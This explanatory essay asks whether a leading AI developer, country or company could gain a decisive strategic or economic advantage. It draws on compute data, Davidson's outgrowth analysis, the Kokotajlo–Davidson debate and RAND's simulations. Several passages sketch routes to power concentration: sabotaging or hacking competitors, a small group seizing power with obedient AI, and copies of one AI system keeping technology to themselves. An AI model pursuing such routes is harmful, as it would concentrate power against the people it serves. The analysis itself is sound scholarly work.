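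Some of his evidence compares models with almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137.

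These comparisons show that the gains did not come from a larger or better first stage. The gains still required computing power, because reinforcement learning uses chips too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also points out that the scores come from tests run under different settings.

Kaplan's more direct evidence is that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest models may be exceptions, and one commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thinks the figure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models using more. But the same commenter now guesses that one series of Claude models took 25,000 H100s to train, down from an earlier estimate of about 50,000.

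An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running at 40% of that speed, about 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That many chips would be less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about a sixtieth of OpenAI's. Many companies and governments could afford that much computing power if they knew how to use it.

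Working out how to build an AI model takes much more computing power than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only a minority on final training runs. A rival that learns the results can skip the experiments that failed, so diffusion (the spread of a leader's technology through trade, copying, leaks or theft) lets a follower develop the same technology with less computing power.

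Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a major advance in method, but they gave OpenAI a lead of only four or five months. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days later, the lag in Raschka's data, and DeepSeek published its method. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025 and scored 140 on the index where o1 scored 142.5.

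Rivals could see that o1 worked and test its answers. Methods that make training cheaper may stay private for longer, because customers see no sign of them. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their data. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he also said publishing even the rough figure for training compute hurt the company competitively.

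Anthropic behaves as if its private knowledge were valuable. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that the public record understates Anthropic's advantage, though it does not show by how much.

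Much of the progress was public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Any developer could use these improvements, so they raised everyone's capabilities together. The experiment used tiny training runs, and the largest developers also have private data, so it provides little evidence about their own advances.

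Even a public method may be worth more to a developer with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, one design saves 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

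Computing power also affects who finds the next method. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that less than half of it was due to AI, once one allows for the extra chips Anthropic bought to test its researchers' ideas. The exponents are guesses, although Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this exact equation.

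In this model, a developer with twice a rival's experimental computing power and equally productive researchers progresses about 37% faster. If its AI also doubles its researchers' productivity while the rival's does not, it progresses twice as fast. This advantage could compound if the developer kept its best model to itself. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but his claim implies that the size of a developer's training runs does not show how large its lead is.

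### Chip export controls

American developers could all bid for the same chips, but their Chinese rivals could not. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker versions, such as the H800, to stay within the rules, but the government restricted those a year later. It has since loosened some limits, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

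Chinese developers knew the strategy, but export controls made it slower and more expensive to follow. If computing power were decisive, they should have fallen steadily further behind.

Buying computing power has not so far given one AI a decisive advantage, at least by public measures. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) cites the leading Chinese labs as an example of developers that compete globally on capability with fewer resources. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, while Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, was about six months behind.

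The controls may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them, and the gap may be wider on private tests. A follower also needs fewer chips than a leader, for the reasons above. The controls probably do more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve than to stop them from reproducing what others have already done. If so, unequal access to chips would matter much more to a Chinese company trying to take the lead than to one content to stay a few months behind.

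The low cost of training could also make it harder for governments to control AI by monitoring large computing centres. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough to train AI, or may already be. That would make it harder for any one company, state or AI system to keep the technology to itself.

### The largest developers beside the rest of the world

A share of AI computing power is a share of one small industry, so the table below compares it with broader resources. No developer is the largest in every row, so the table uses OpenAI for computing power, electricity and planned spending, and Anthropic for revenue. The world figures for output and investment are approximations based on International Monetary Fund data. The world figures for electricity come from the energy think tank Ember, and those for military spending come from the Stockholm International Peace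 Research Institute.

| Resource | Developer | World | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | OpenAI: 1.74 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | About 16 million (end of 2025) | 11% |
| Annual revenue against GDP | Anthropic: $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, annualised) | About $117 trillion (2025) | 0.06% |
| Annual investment | OpenAI: $50 billion on computing (plan for 2026) | About $30 trillion (2025) | 0.2% |
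| Electricity | OpenAI: at most 17 terawatt-hours a year (capacity at end of 2025) | About 31,000 terawatt-hours (2024) | 0.05% |
| Military spending, for scale | OpenAI: the same $50 billion | $2.7 trillion (2024) | 2% |

Two of these comparisons overstate the developers' size. Revenue includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers, which GDP does not count twice. OpenAI's spending is mostly rent, and the investment that this rent pays for appears in the accounts of cloud companies. The whole AI industry is much larger than any one developer. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of all investment in the world.

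Computing power is the only row in which a developer already has a substantial share, so it is the natural one to project forward. OpenAI's 11% corresponds to log-odds of −2.10. If its computing power kept quadrupling each year while everyone else's kept tripling, the continuous gap would be

$$\ln 4-\ln 3\approx 0.288$$

a year, and OpenAI would reach half of the world total after 2.10/0.288, or about 7.3 years, in the spring of 2033. With the 4.5-fold growth it achieved in 2025, it would take 5.2 years.

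A small change in assumptions can greatly change the projected share of computing power held by leading AI developers. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They hold about 80% within five years. If everyone else's computing power tripled each year instead, the two would hold only 51% after five years. The world total in Epoch AI's version includes the two leaders, so the more they take, the less is left for others. Everyone else's annual growth therefore has to fall from 2.75-fold in the first year to less than 1.3-fold in the fifth.

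OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, because newer chips are more efficient. Neither growth rate can continue for long. If both rates held until 2033, when OpenAI would have half of the world's AI computing power, the company would need about 5,800 gigawatts. The whole world generated an average of about 3,500 gigawatts in 2024.

Money would run short too. Once the leaders use most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to dramatically speed up growth across the whole economy.

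## One country or company outgrowing the rest of the world

If AI sped up growth across the whole economy, the argument that strategies open to everyone give no one a decisive advantage might fail. With increasing returns, the largest country would outgrow the others even if they all followed the same growth law.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves military responses out of the analysis.

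### Why AI could make growth accelerate

Davidson estimates that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Growth is limited partly because a country can turn output into factories but not into workers, and extra machines are no use if nobody can run them. AI that could do all mental work, and all physical work through robots, would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour.

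This loop makes growth fast, but does not by itself make it accelerate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce everything it runs on, including robots and chips. He finds that, even without new technology, its output could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

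In Binder's calculation, an economy ten times as large has the same doubling time. If every country automated at once, their shares would therefore stay the same, as the open-to-all argument predicts. Only a head start would change them. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If a country with 25% of world output quadrupled it while everyone else stood still, its share would rise to 57%. But Binder expects slower growth at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time. At that pace, a two-year head start would raise the share only to about 32%.

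Growth accelerates only if an economy becomes more productive as it gets larger. New ideas could raise productivity in this way, because a larger economy can run more AI researchers and every factory can use the same improved robot design. But good ideas get harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from better technology and higher output outweighs these diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced runaway growth within six years.

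The economists Trammell and Korinek, who review research on full automation, conclude that automating production would sharply raise growth on its own, but automating research might not. Fast growth is therefore better supported than accelerating growth, but a large economy would need accelerating growth to pull away from smaller ones. Davidson acknowledges that most economists expect neither kind of growth.

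### One growth law, unequal results

Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting output and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose $k$ is 0.01 a year, and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy's output | Smaller economy's output | Larger economy's growth rate | Larger economy's share |
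|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 4% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 98% |

The smaller economy would reach an output of 2 in year 50, so it follows the same path as the larger one, always 50 years behind. The larger economy's share rises because, as time goes on, 50 years of growth makes a much greater difference to output.

Davidson's version starts from today's growth rates. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach the stage where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other, or more than 99% of their combined output.

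In year 50 of the first example, the equation divides by zero and the larger economy's output becomes infinite. The equation must become inaccurate before then, because factories take time to build and the supply of energy and materials is finite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that industrial growth will keep accelerating until natural resources become scarce.

Whether the leader stays ahead depends on how the equation fails. If growth reaches a top speed of one doubling every two years and stays there, a country that is 14 years ahead remains 128 times as large as the second country. If output itself reaches a ceiling, the second country reaches the same ceiling 14 years later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

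### Trade and the 50% threshold

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters formed a trading bloc, it would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. Under these assumptions, a country or bloc would need just over half of world output to refuse to trade with everyone else and still outgrow them.

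A party above the threshold would also have more bargaining power. It could insist on terms that preserved its lead, because it would outgrow the rest of the world even without a deal. A country with 25% of world output could not credibly threaten to walk away, since its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading. Davidson adds that splitting the gains from trade so that nobody's share changes looks like a natural bargain, and that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

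Davidson thinks a country could still come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and he calculates that if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72%. China, which now produces about a fifth of world output, would have two-thirds after the same rise. Britain's example is weak support for his view, because its rise took four centuries and ended far short of half.

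A bloc may be a more realistic candidate. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. But his equation implies that a bloc with a bare majority would pull ahead very slowly at first.

| Larger bloc's starting share | Share after its output grows tenfold | Share after its output grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% |
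| 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 75% | 95% | 99.5% |

These numbers also depend on strong increasing returns. In Davidson's equation, the amount added each year is proportional to the square of output. If the power were 1.2 instead of 2, a bloc that started with 60% would have only 65% after growing tenfold and 72% after growing a hundredfold. We don't know which power would be closer to the truth, because nobody has observed a fully automated economy. With weak increasing returns, a bloc with a small majority could lose it to an ordinary setback long before it pulled far ahead.

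### Depending on other countries' factories

The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson's main example is semiconductors, because their supply chain runs through many countries. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, already knows.

Davidson replies that the loss from ending trade might be worth accepting. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate a better deal. And if output were doubling every year or faster, even a large loss would not last long.

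That reply relies on every country losing the same proportion of its output. Suppose a country with 60% of world output cut off trade and lost two thirds of its output, while the others, still trading with each other, lost only one third of theirs. Its share would drop to about 43%, and the others would then outgrow it. The country leading in AI could easily lose more than the others if it depends on factories abroad.

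### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. Countries behind the leader can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century by adopting existing technology. This kind of copying would work against increasing returns.

In the example with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger economy initially grows by 2% a year and the smaller by 1%, so diffusion stops the gap from widening if it adds one percentage point to the smaller economy's growth. By year 40, it would have to add 8.3 points, slightly more than the gap between Chinese and American growth in the three decades after 1980. Diffusion is therefore most effective if it starts early, before the leader's growth has accelerated much.

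A leader may find it hard to stop rivals from copying its technology. Davidson notes that OpenAI made its reasoning models easier to reproduce merely by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of its performance. When a company sells access to a model, customers can train their own models on its answers. Rivals can buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

The leading country's companies would want to make these sales. Suppose the country produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40, and a sale adds 2 to the country's output and 4 to everyone else's. Both sides get richer, but the country's share of world output falls from 60% to 58.5%. The seller has no reason to care about that share, so a government that wanted to increase it would have to block sales that enriched its own citizens. Similarly, an AI that only tried to earn as much money as possible could become very rich by making deals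 that gave its rivals the means to keep up.

Davidson expects much of the new production to take place outside the leading country anyway. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

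He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and economy, or if the United States and its allies extended export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure how fast technology would spread after such a transition, or how hard any government would try to stop it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses simulations to study when a temporary lead would last.

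The spread of technology may not always close gaps between countries. Average income in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although most of the technology of the Industrial Revolution has been public for generations. A country may need capital, reliable electricity and skilled managers before it can use what it copies. But Mali's experience is weak evidence of how quickly a rival such as China could catch up.

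### Whether a winning bloc would split

The last of the four objections is that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresee that it could later split and leave them behind. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could trade among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent such splits. Members of a democratic alliance may doubt that some of them would later find an equally strong reason to exclude the rest, and a national government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away. The objection is therefore stronger against a loose alliance than against a single country, and it would be weaker still against many copies of one AI system with the same goal.

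### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also increase its resources by claiming what nobody owns. Davidson argues that a country that controlled most of the solar system would dominate economically, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, since other countries would notice and have every reason to claim their own part.

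Even dividing the solar system's energy in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country has 90% of world output because its technology is better. On Earth, the others catch up once everyone reaches the same technological limits. But if the country claims 90% of the solar system's energy before then, it keeps its lead even after the others match its technology.

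*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first to build in space might get more than a proportional share. It considers a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors that orbit the sun and power the mining and manufacturing needed to make more collectors. It estimates that the collectors' total area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years, so a rival that noticed a $500 million project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first builder could also put its collectors closer to the sun and shade everyone else's. The author describes the construction timescales as a subjective opinion.

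A commenter replied that a year's delay would indeed be decisive, so no faction with the necessary technology would wait that long. This is essentially the open-to-all argument, but only factions able to get into space could protect themselves this way. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss how rivals might respond, for example by jamming satellites or attacking launch sites.

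A country or company may not need resources from space to outgrow the rest of the world. Commenting on the essay about Dyson swarms, Davidson guessed that Earth has enough room for accelerating growth to be decisive there first.

### Nine doublings for a company

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its own research before anyone else, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, because AI would do far more of that work than people would.

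But the company would also need more physical capital, such as factories, machines and power stations, than everyone else combined, because mental labour needs something to act on. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output, which is far too much to buy. He supposes the company instead acquires $1 trillion of capital and uses it to build more. After nine doublings it would have $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else combined if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. This would take about nine months at one doubling a month, or about nine years at one a year.

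Even the first $1 trillion is a large assumption, since OpenAI planned to spend only $50 billion on computing in 2026. Starting from that amount would add four more doublings.

The outcome depends on how many times the company's stock of factories and robots can double before others have equally good AI. Davidson allows nine months. One doubling a month would be just enough for the company to outgrow the rest of the world. With one doubling a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion in capital when its monopoly ended, or 0.4% of the total. If everyone's capital then doubled at the same rate, its share would stay at 0.4%.

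Davidson estimates about one doubling a year just after AI can match human workers, so he originally bet against the company. He now thinks the relevant period comes after AI research has automated itself and quickly produced much better software, when the company would have far more capable AI to design its robots. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still bet against it in later comments.

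The doubling time could start out longer and shorten as the company grew. One commenter on Davidson's analysis pointed out that a company whose capital at first grew at a rate of one doubling every 2.4 months could still complete nine doublings in about nine months if its growth rate rose continuously, doubling with every three doublings of capital. In the scenario Davidson considered most plausible after his revision, a company has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital. To pass $400 trillion in that time, it would need to double its capital every 17 days on average.

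Diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can act as a single party and refuse any deal that would help others catch up. But its own government would have to stand aside while it gained industrial power that it could turn into weapons. Its size would also start to raise its costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the same feedback between AI and output can describe a whole economy or one AI firm, and that a growing firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price. That may be true of a firm with a small share of the market, but not of one trying to acquire half of the world's capital.

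### Kokotajlo's disagreement with Davidson

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks Davidson overestimates how much technology would spread to rivals. In the comments on Davidson's analysis, he argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If one country's technology were advancing 100 times as fast as normal, rivals would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also argued that spying would get harder once AI systems did the research and no human knew the secrets.

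Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo then realised that they were imagining different rivals. Davidson assumed that other countries would have powerful AI or could buy it from competing American companies. Kokotajlo assumed that the leader would keep its best systems to itself for at least a few months. Davidson accepted that German firms using AI six months out of date might then be too slow to catch up. But he expected rapid progress in software to slow eventually, after which others would have AI about as good as the leader's and could still recover if building up industry took years more.

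Kokotajlo expected industry to expand too quickly for that. He thought even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson also gave more weight to existing companies' bargaining power. ASML, for example, could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its suppliers.

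Much of this disagreement is about how many times the leader could double its capital before others had comparable AI. Evidence about today's economy does little to settle it. Binder's calculation supports about one doubling a year with existing methods, which would be far too slow for a company with a six-month lead. Kokotajlo's view requires much faster machinery that nobody has yet designed.

A country that produced most of the world's output might still be unable to dominate the rest. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. One reply was that a country so far ahead would eventually have the technology to disable those weapons. An economic lead would then be decisive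 only if it became a large enough technological lead. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Davidson discusses why twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This fits his estimate that output has doubled about every 30 years, but it assumes that the smaller country has not copied the larger one's technology.

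### A lead of a few months

Kokotajlo had argued earlier, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that a 30-year lead would be decisive, and that rapid development could compress 30 years of progress into months. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded from this that no single project would get far ahead, because progress would be gradual and spread across many projects. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

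As evidence, he claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes from 30 years before until it ran out of ammunition. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give as large an advantage as 30 years had, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. He thought technology projects often had leads of that length.

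Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries, plus any that it has made and kept secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it discovers more than any other project and adds to its lead, even though the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total.

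Outgrowing the rest of the world depends on keeping secrets. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy, especially since it would need to do so for only a few years. He noted that the Soviet Union still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb after its spies had penetrated the American project. Investors would also let AI companies lose money for years, so a company would not have to reveal its methods by selling products.

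Kokotajlo later found a flaw in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains ten ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If progress speeds up and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

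He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Likewise, in Davidson's equation the smaller economy stays 50 years behind however fast both grow. This holds only if each party generates all of its own progress. If 90% of a project's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

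Suppose that everyone in the example gains 100 public ideas a year and the leader also finds 11 in secret, about 10% of its total. The leader would take about 24 years to collect the 270 extra secrets it needs, even if its rival found none. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He had asked how well a project could keep its secrets, but not how much of its progress depended on them.

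He still believed that a 30-year lead had been enough for a decisive advantage during and after the Industrial Revolution. He also thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. If the leader in the example kept 30% of its ideas secret, it would find about 43 secrets a year and need a little over six years to collect the extra 270. A transition would have to last at least that long for the lead to reach three years, and the leader's rivals would have to keep publishing what they found.

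## RAND's simulations of a lasting economic lead

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a leader would grow faster than its rivals could copy it. In February 2026 the American policy research organisation RAND published a study in which Sytsma built a mathematical model that allows either outcome and ran it 4,000 times under different assumptions. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The same rules apply to both, but the leader starts between three months and two years ahead.

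Sytsma asks when that head start becomes a decisive economic advantage, a lead that keeps widening by itself until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes the direction of the gap rather than its size, so a leader whose income is 10% higher may have a decisive economic advantage, while one that is ten times as rich may not. The concept is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it concerns income, not military power.

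### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

The model follows three ratios between the leader and the follower. Technology is how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce. Deployment is how much AI adds to the bloc's workforce. Hardware is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run the AI. Let $x$, $z$ and $h$ be the natural logarithms of these ratios, so that 0 means the blocs are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gaps then change each year according to

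$$\dot x=\phi+\lambda_x x+\beta\min(z,h),$$

$$\dot z=\xi+\rho x+\lambda_z z-\tau\max(z-h,0),$$

$$\dot h=\psi+\mu y+\lambda_h h,$$

where $y$ is the gap in income per person.

The first term in each equation represents the head start. If $\phi$ is 0.5, for example, the leader's technology pulls about 65% ahead in a year. These terms fade after the head start ends, and the remaining terms determine whether the gap lasts.

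| Parameter | Meaning | Range sampled | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of past research; estimates for automated AI research |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
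| $\beta$ | How much using AI more widely improves it | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| $\rho$ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| $\tau$ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| $\mu$ | How strongly an income lead speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.10 | Hardware spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |

The most important parameter, $\lambda_x$, combines the effect of diffusion, which helps the follower catch up, with that of AI speeding up AI research, which helps the leader pull away. If $\lambda_x$ is −0.14, a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it.

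Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If capital adjusts quickly, a bloc with twice the technology and the same deployment has twice the income. If it adjusts slowly, that bloc starts with about 62% more income and approaches twice the income as it builds up capital.

### How two shrinking gaps can grow together

Suppose that the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and both the technology gap and the deployment gap would shrink if nothing linked them. Writing $a=-\lambda_x$ and $b=-\lambda_z$ for their rates of decay,

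$$\dot x=\beta z-ax,\qquad \dot z=\rho x-bz.$$

The technology gap grows when $z/x$ is greater than $a/\beta$. The deployment gap grows when $z/x$ is less than $\rho/b$. Some value of $z/x$ meets both conditions only if $a/\beta<\rho/b$, which is the same as

$$\beta\rho>ab.$$

If this holds, the ratio between the gaps settles at a value where both keep growing. If $\beta\rho$ is less than $ab$, both eventually shrink to zero. A positive $\lambda_x$ makes the gaps grow whatever the other parameters are, because the technology gap then grows even without deployment.

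Suppose the leader starts with 65% better technology and 65% more deployment, and each gap would shrink at 20% a year by itself. If capital adjusts quickly, the leader's income per person is about 2.7 times the follower's. The table shows how that ratio changes when $\beta$ and $\rho$ are equal.

| Year | No links | Both links 0.1 | Both links 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
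| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 88 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1,600 |

In the last column, the technology gap loses 20% of its size each year but gains 30% from the deployment gap. The deployment gap likewise loses 20% and gains 30% from the technology gap, so both grow by 10% a year. The turning point is at 0.2, where gains and losses cancel.

These are logarithms, so the gap between the leader's growth rate and the other bloc's keeps widening. If the blocs have equal populations, $y$ is the log-odds of the leader's share of their combined output, so those log-odds rise exponentially rather than linearly.

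### When hardware is scarce

A leader that keeps deploying more AI will eventually run short of hardware. Only the AI it can actually run then adds to its income or improves its technology, so $h$ takes the place of $z$. With fast capital, and writing $c=-\lambda_h$, the equations become

$$\dot x=\beta h-ax,\qquad \dot h=\mu x-(c-\mu)h.$$

By the same reasoning as before, the gaps grow if

$$\beta\mu>a(c-\mu).$$

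Sytsma calls this a reinvestment loop. Higher income buys more hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology, which raises income again.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, reinvestment determines whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks when hardware is scarce. All three gaps decay at 15% a year, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps would grow at about 13% a year. With scarce hardware they shrink, eventually at about 2% a year. But if the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, raising $\mu$ to 0.1, the gaps grow at 5% a year despite the scarcity.

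In a summary of the study, Sytsma applies its reasoning to DeepSeek-R1, which appeared to match leading American models. A follower that catches up in technology may still have much less hardware. In the study's model, the leader's technology would then pull ahead again, because the leader would run more AI and learn more from it.

### What happened in the 4,000 runs

Sytsma tested four lengths of head start with fast and slow capital, using 500 runs for each combination. Each run simulated the two blocs for 20 years, with each parameter drawn uniformly at random from a range.

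| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
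| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made a widening gap more likely to reach a hundredfold in time, but it did not make the gap more likely to widen in the first place. Slow capital made a widening gap less likely to reach a hundredfold in time. Even a three-month head start, which at average strength would put the leader only about 13% ahead in each dimension, led to a hundredfold gap in 39% to 46% of runs.

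With a hundredfold gap in income per person, a leader with the same population as the follower would produce 99% of the two blocs' combined output, and a tenth of its income would be ten times the follower's entire output. A leader with only 4% of the people would still produce about 81%. In the middle group of runs, the equations diverged but the income gap often stayed small. The leader's income in that group was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

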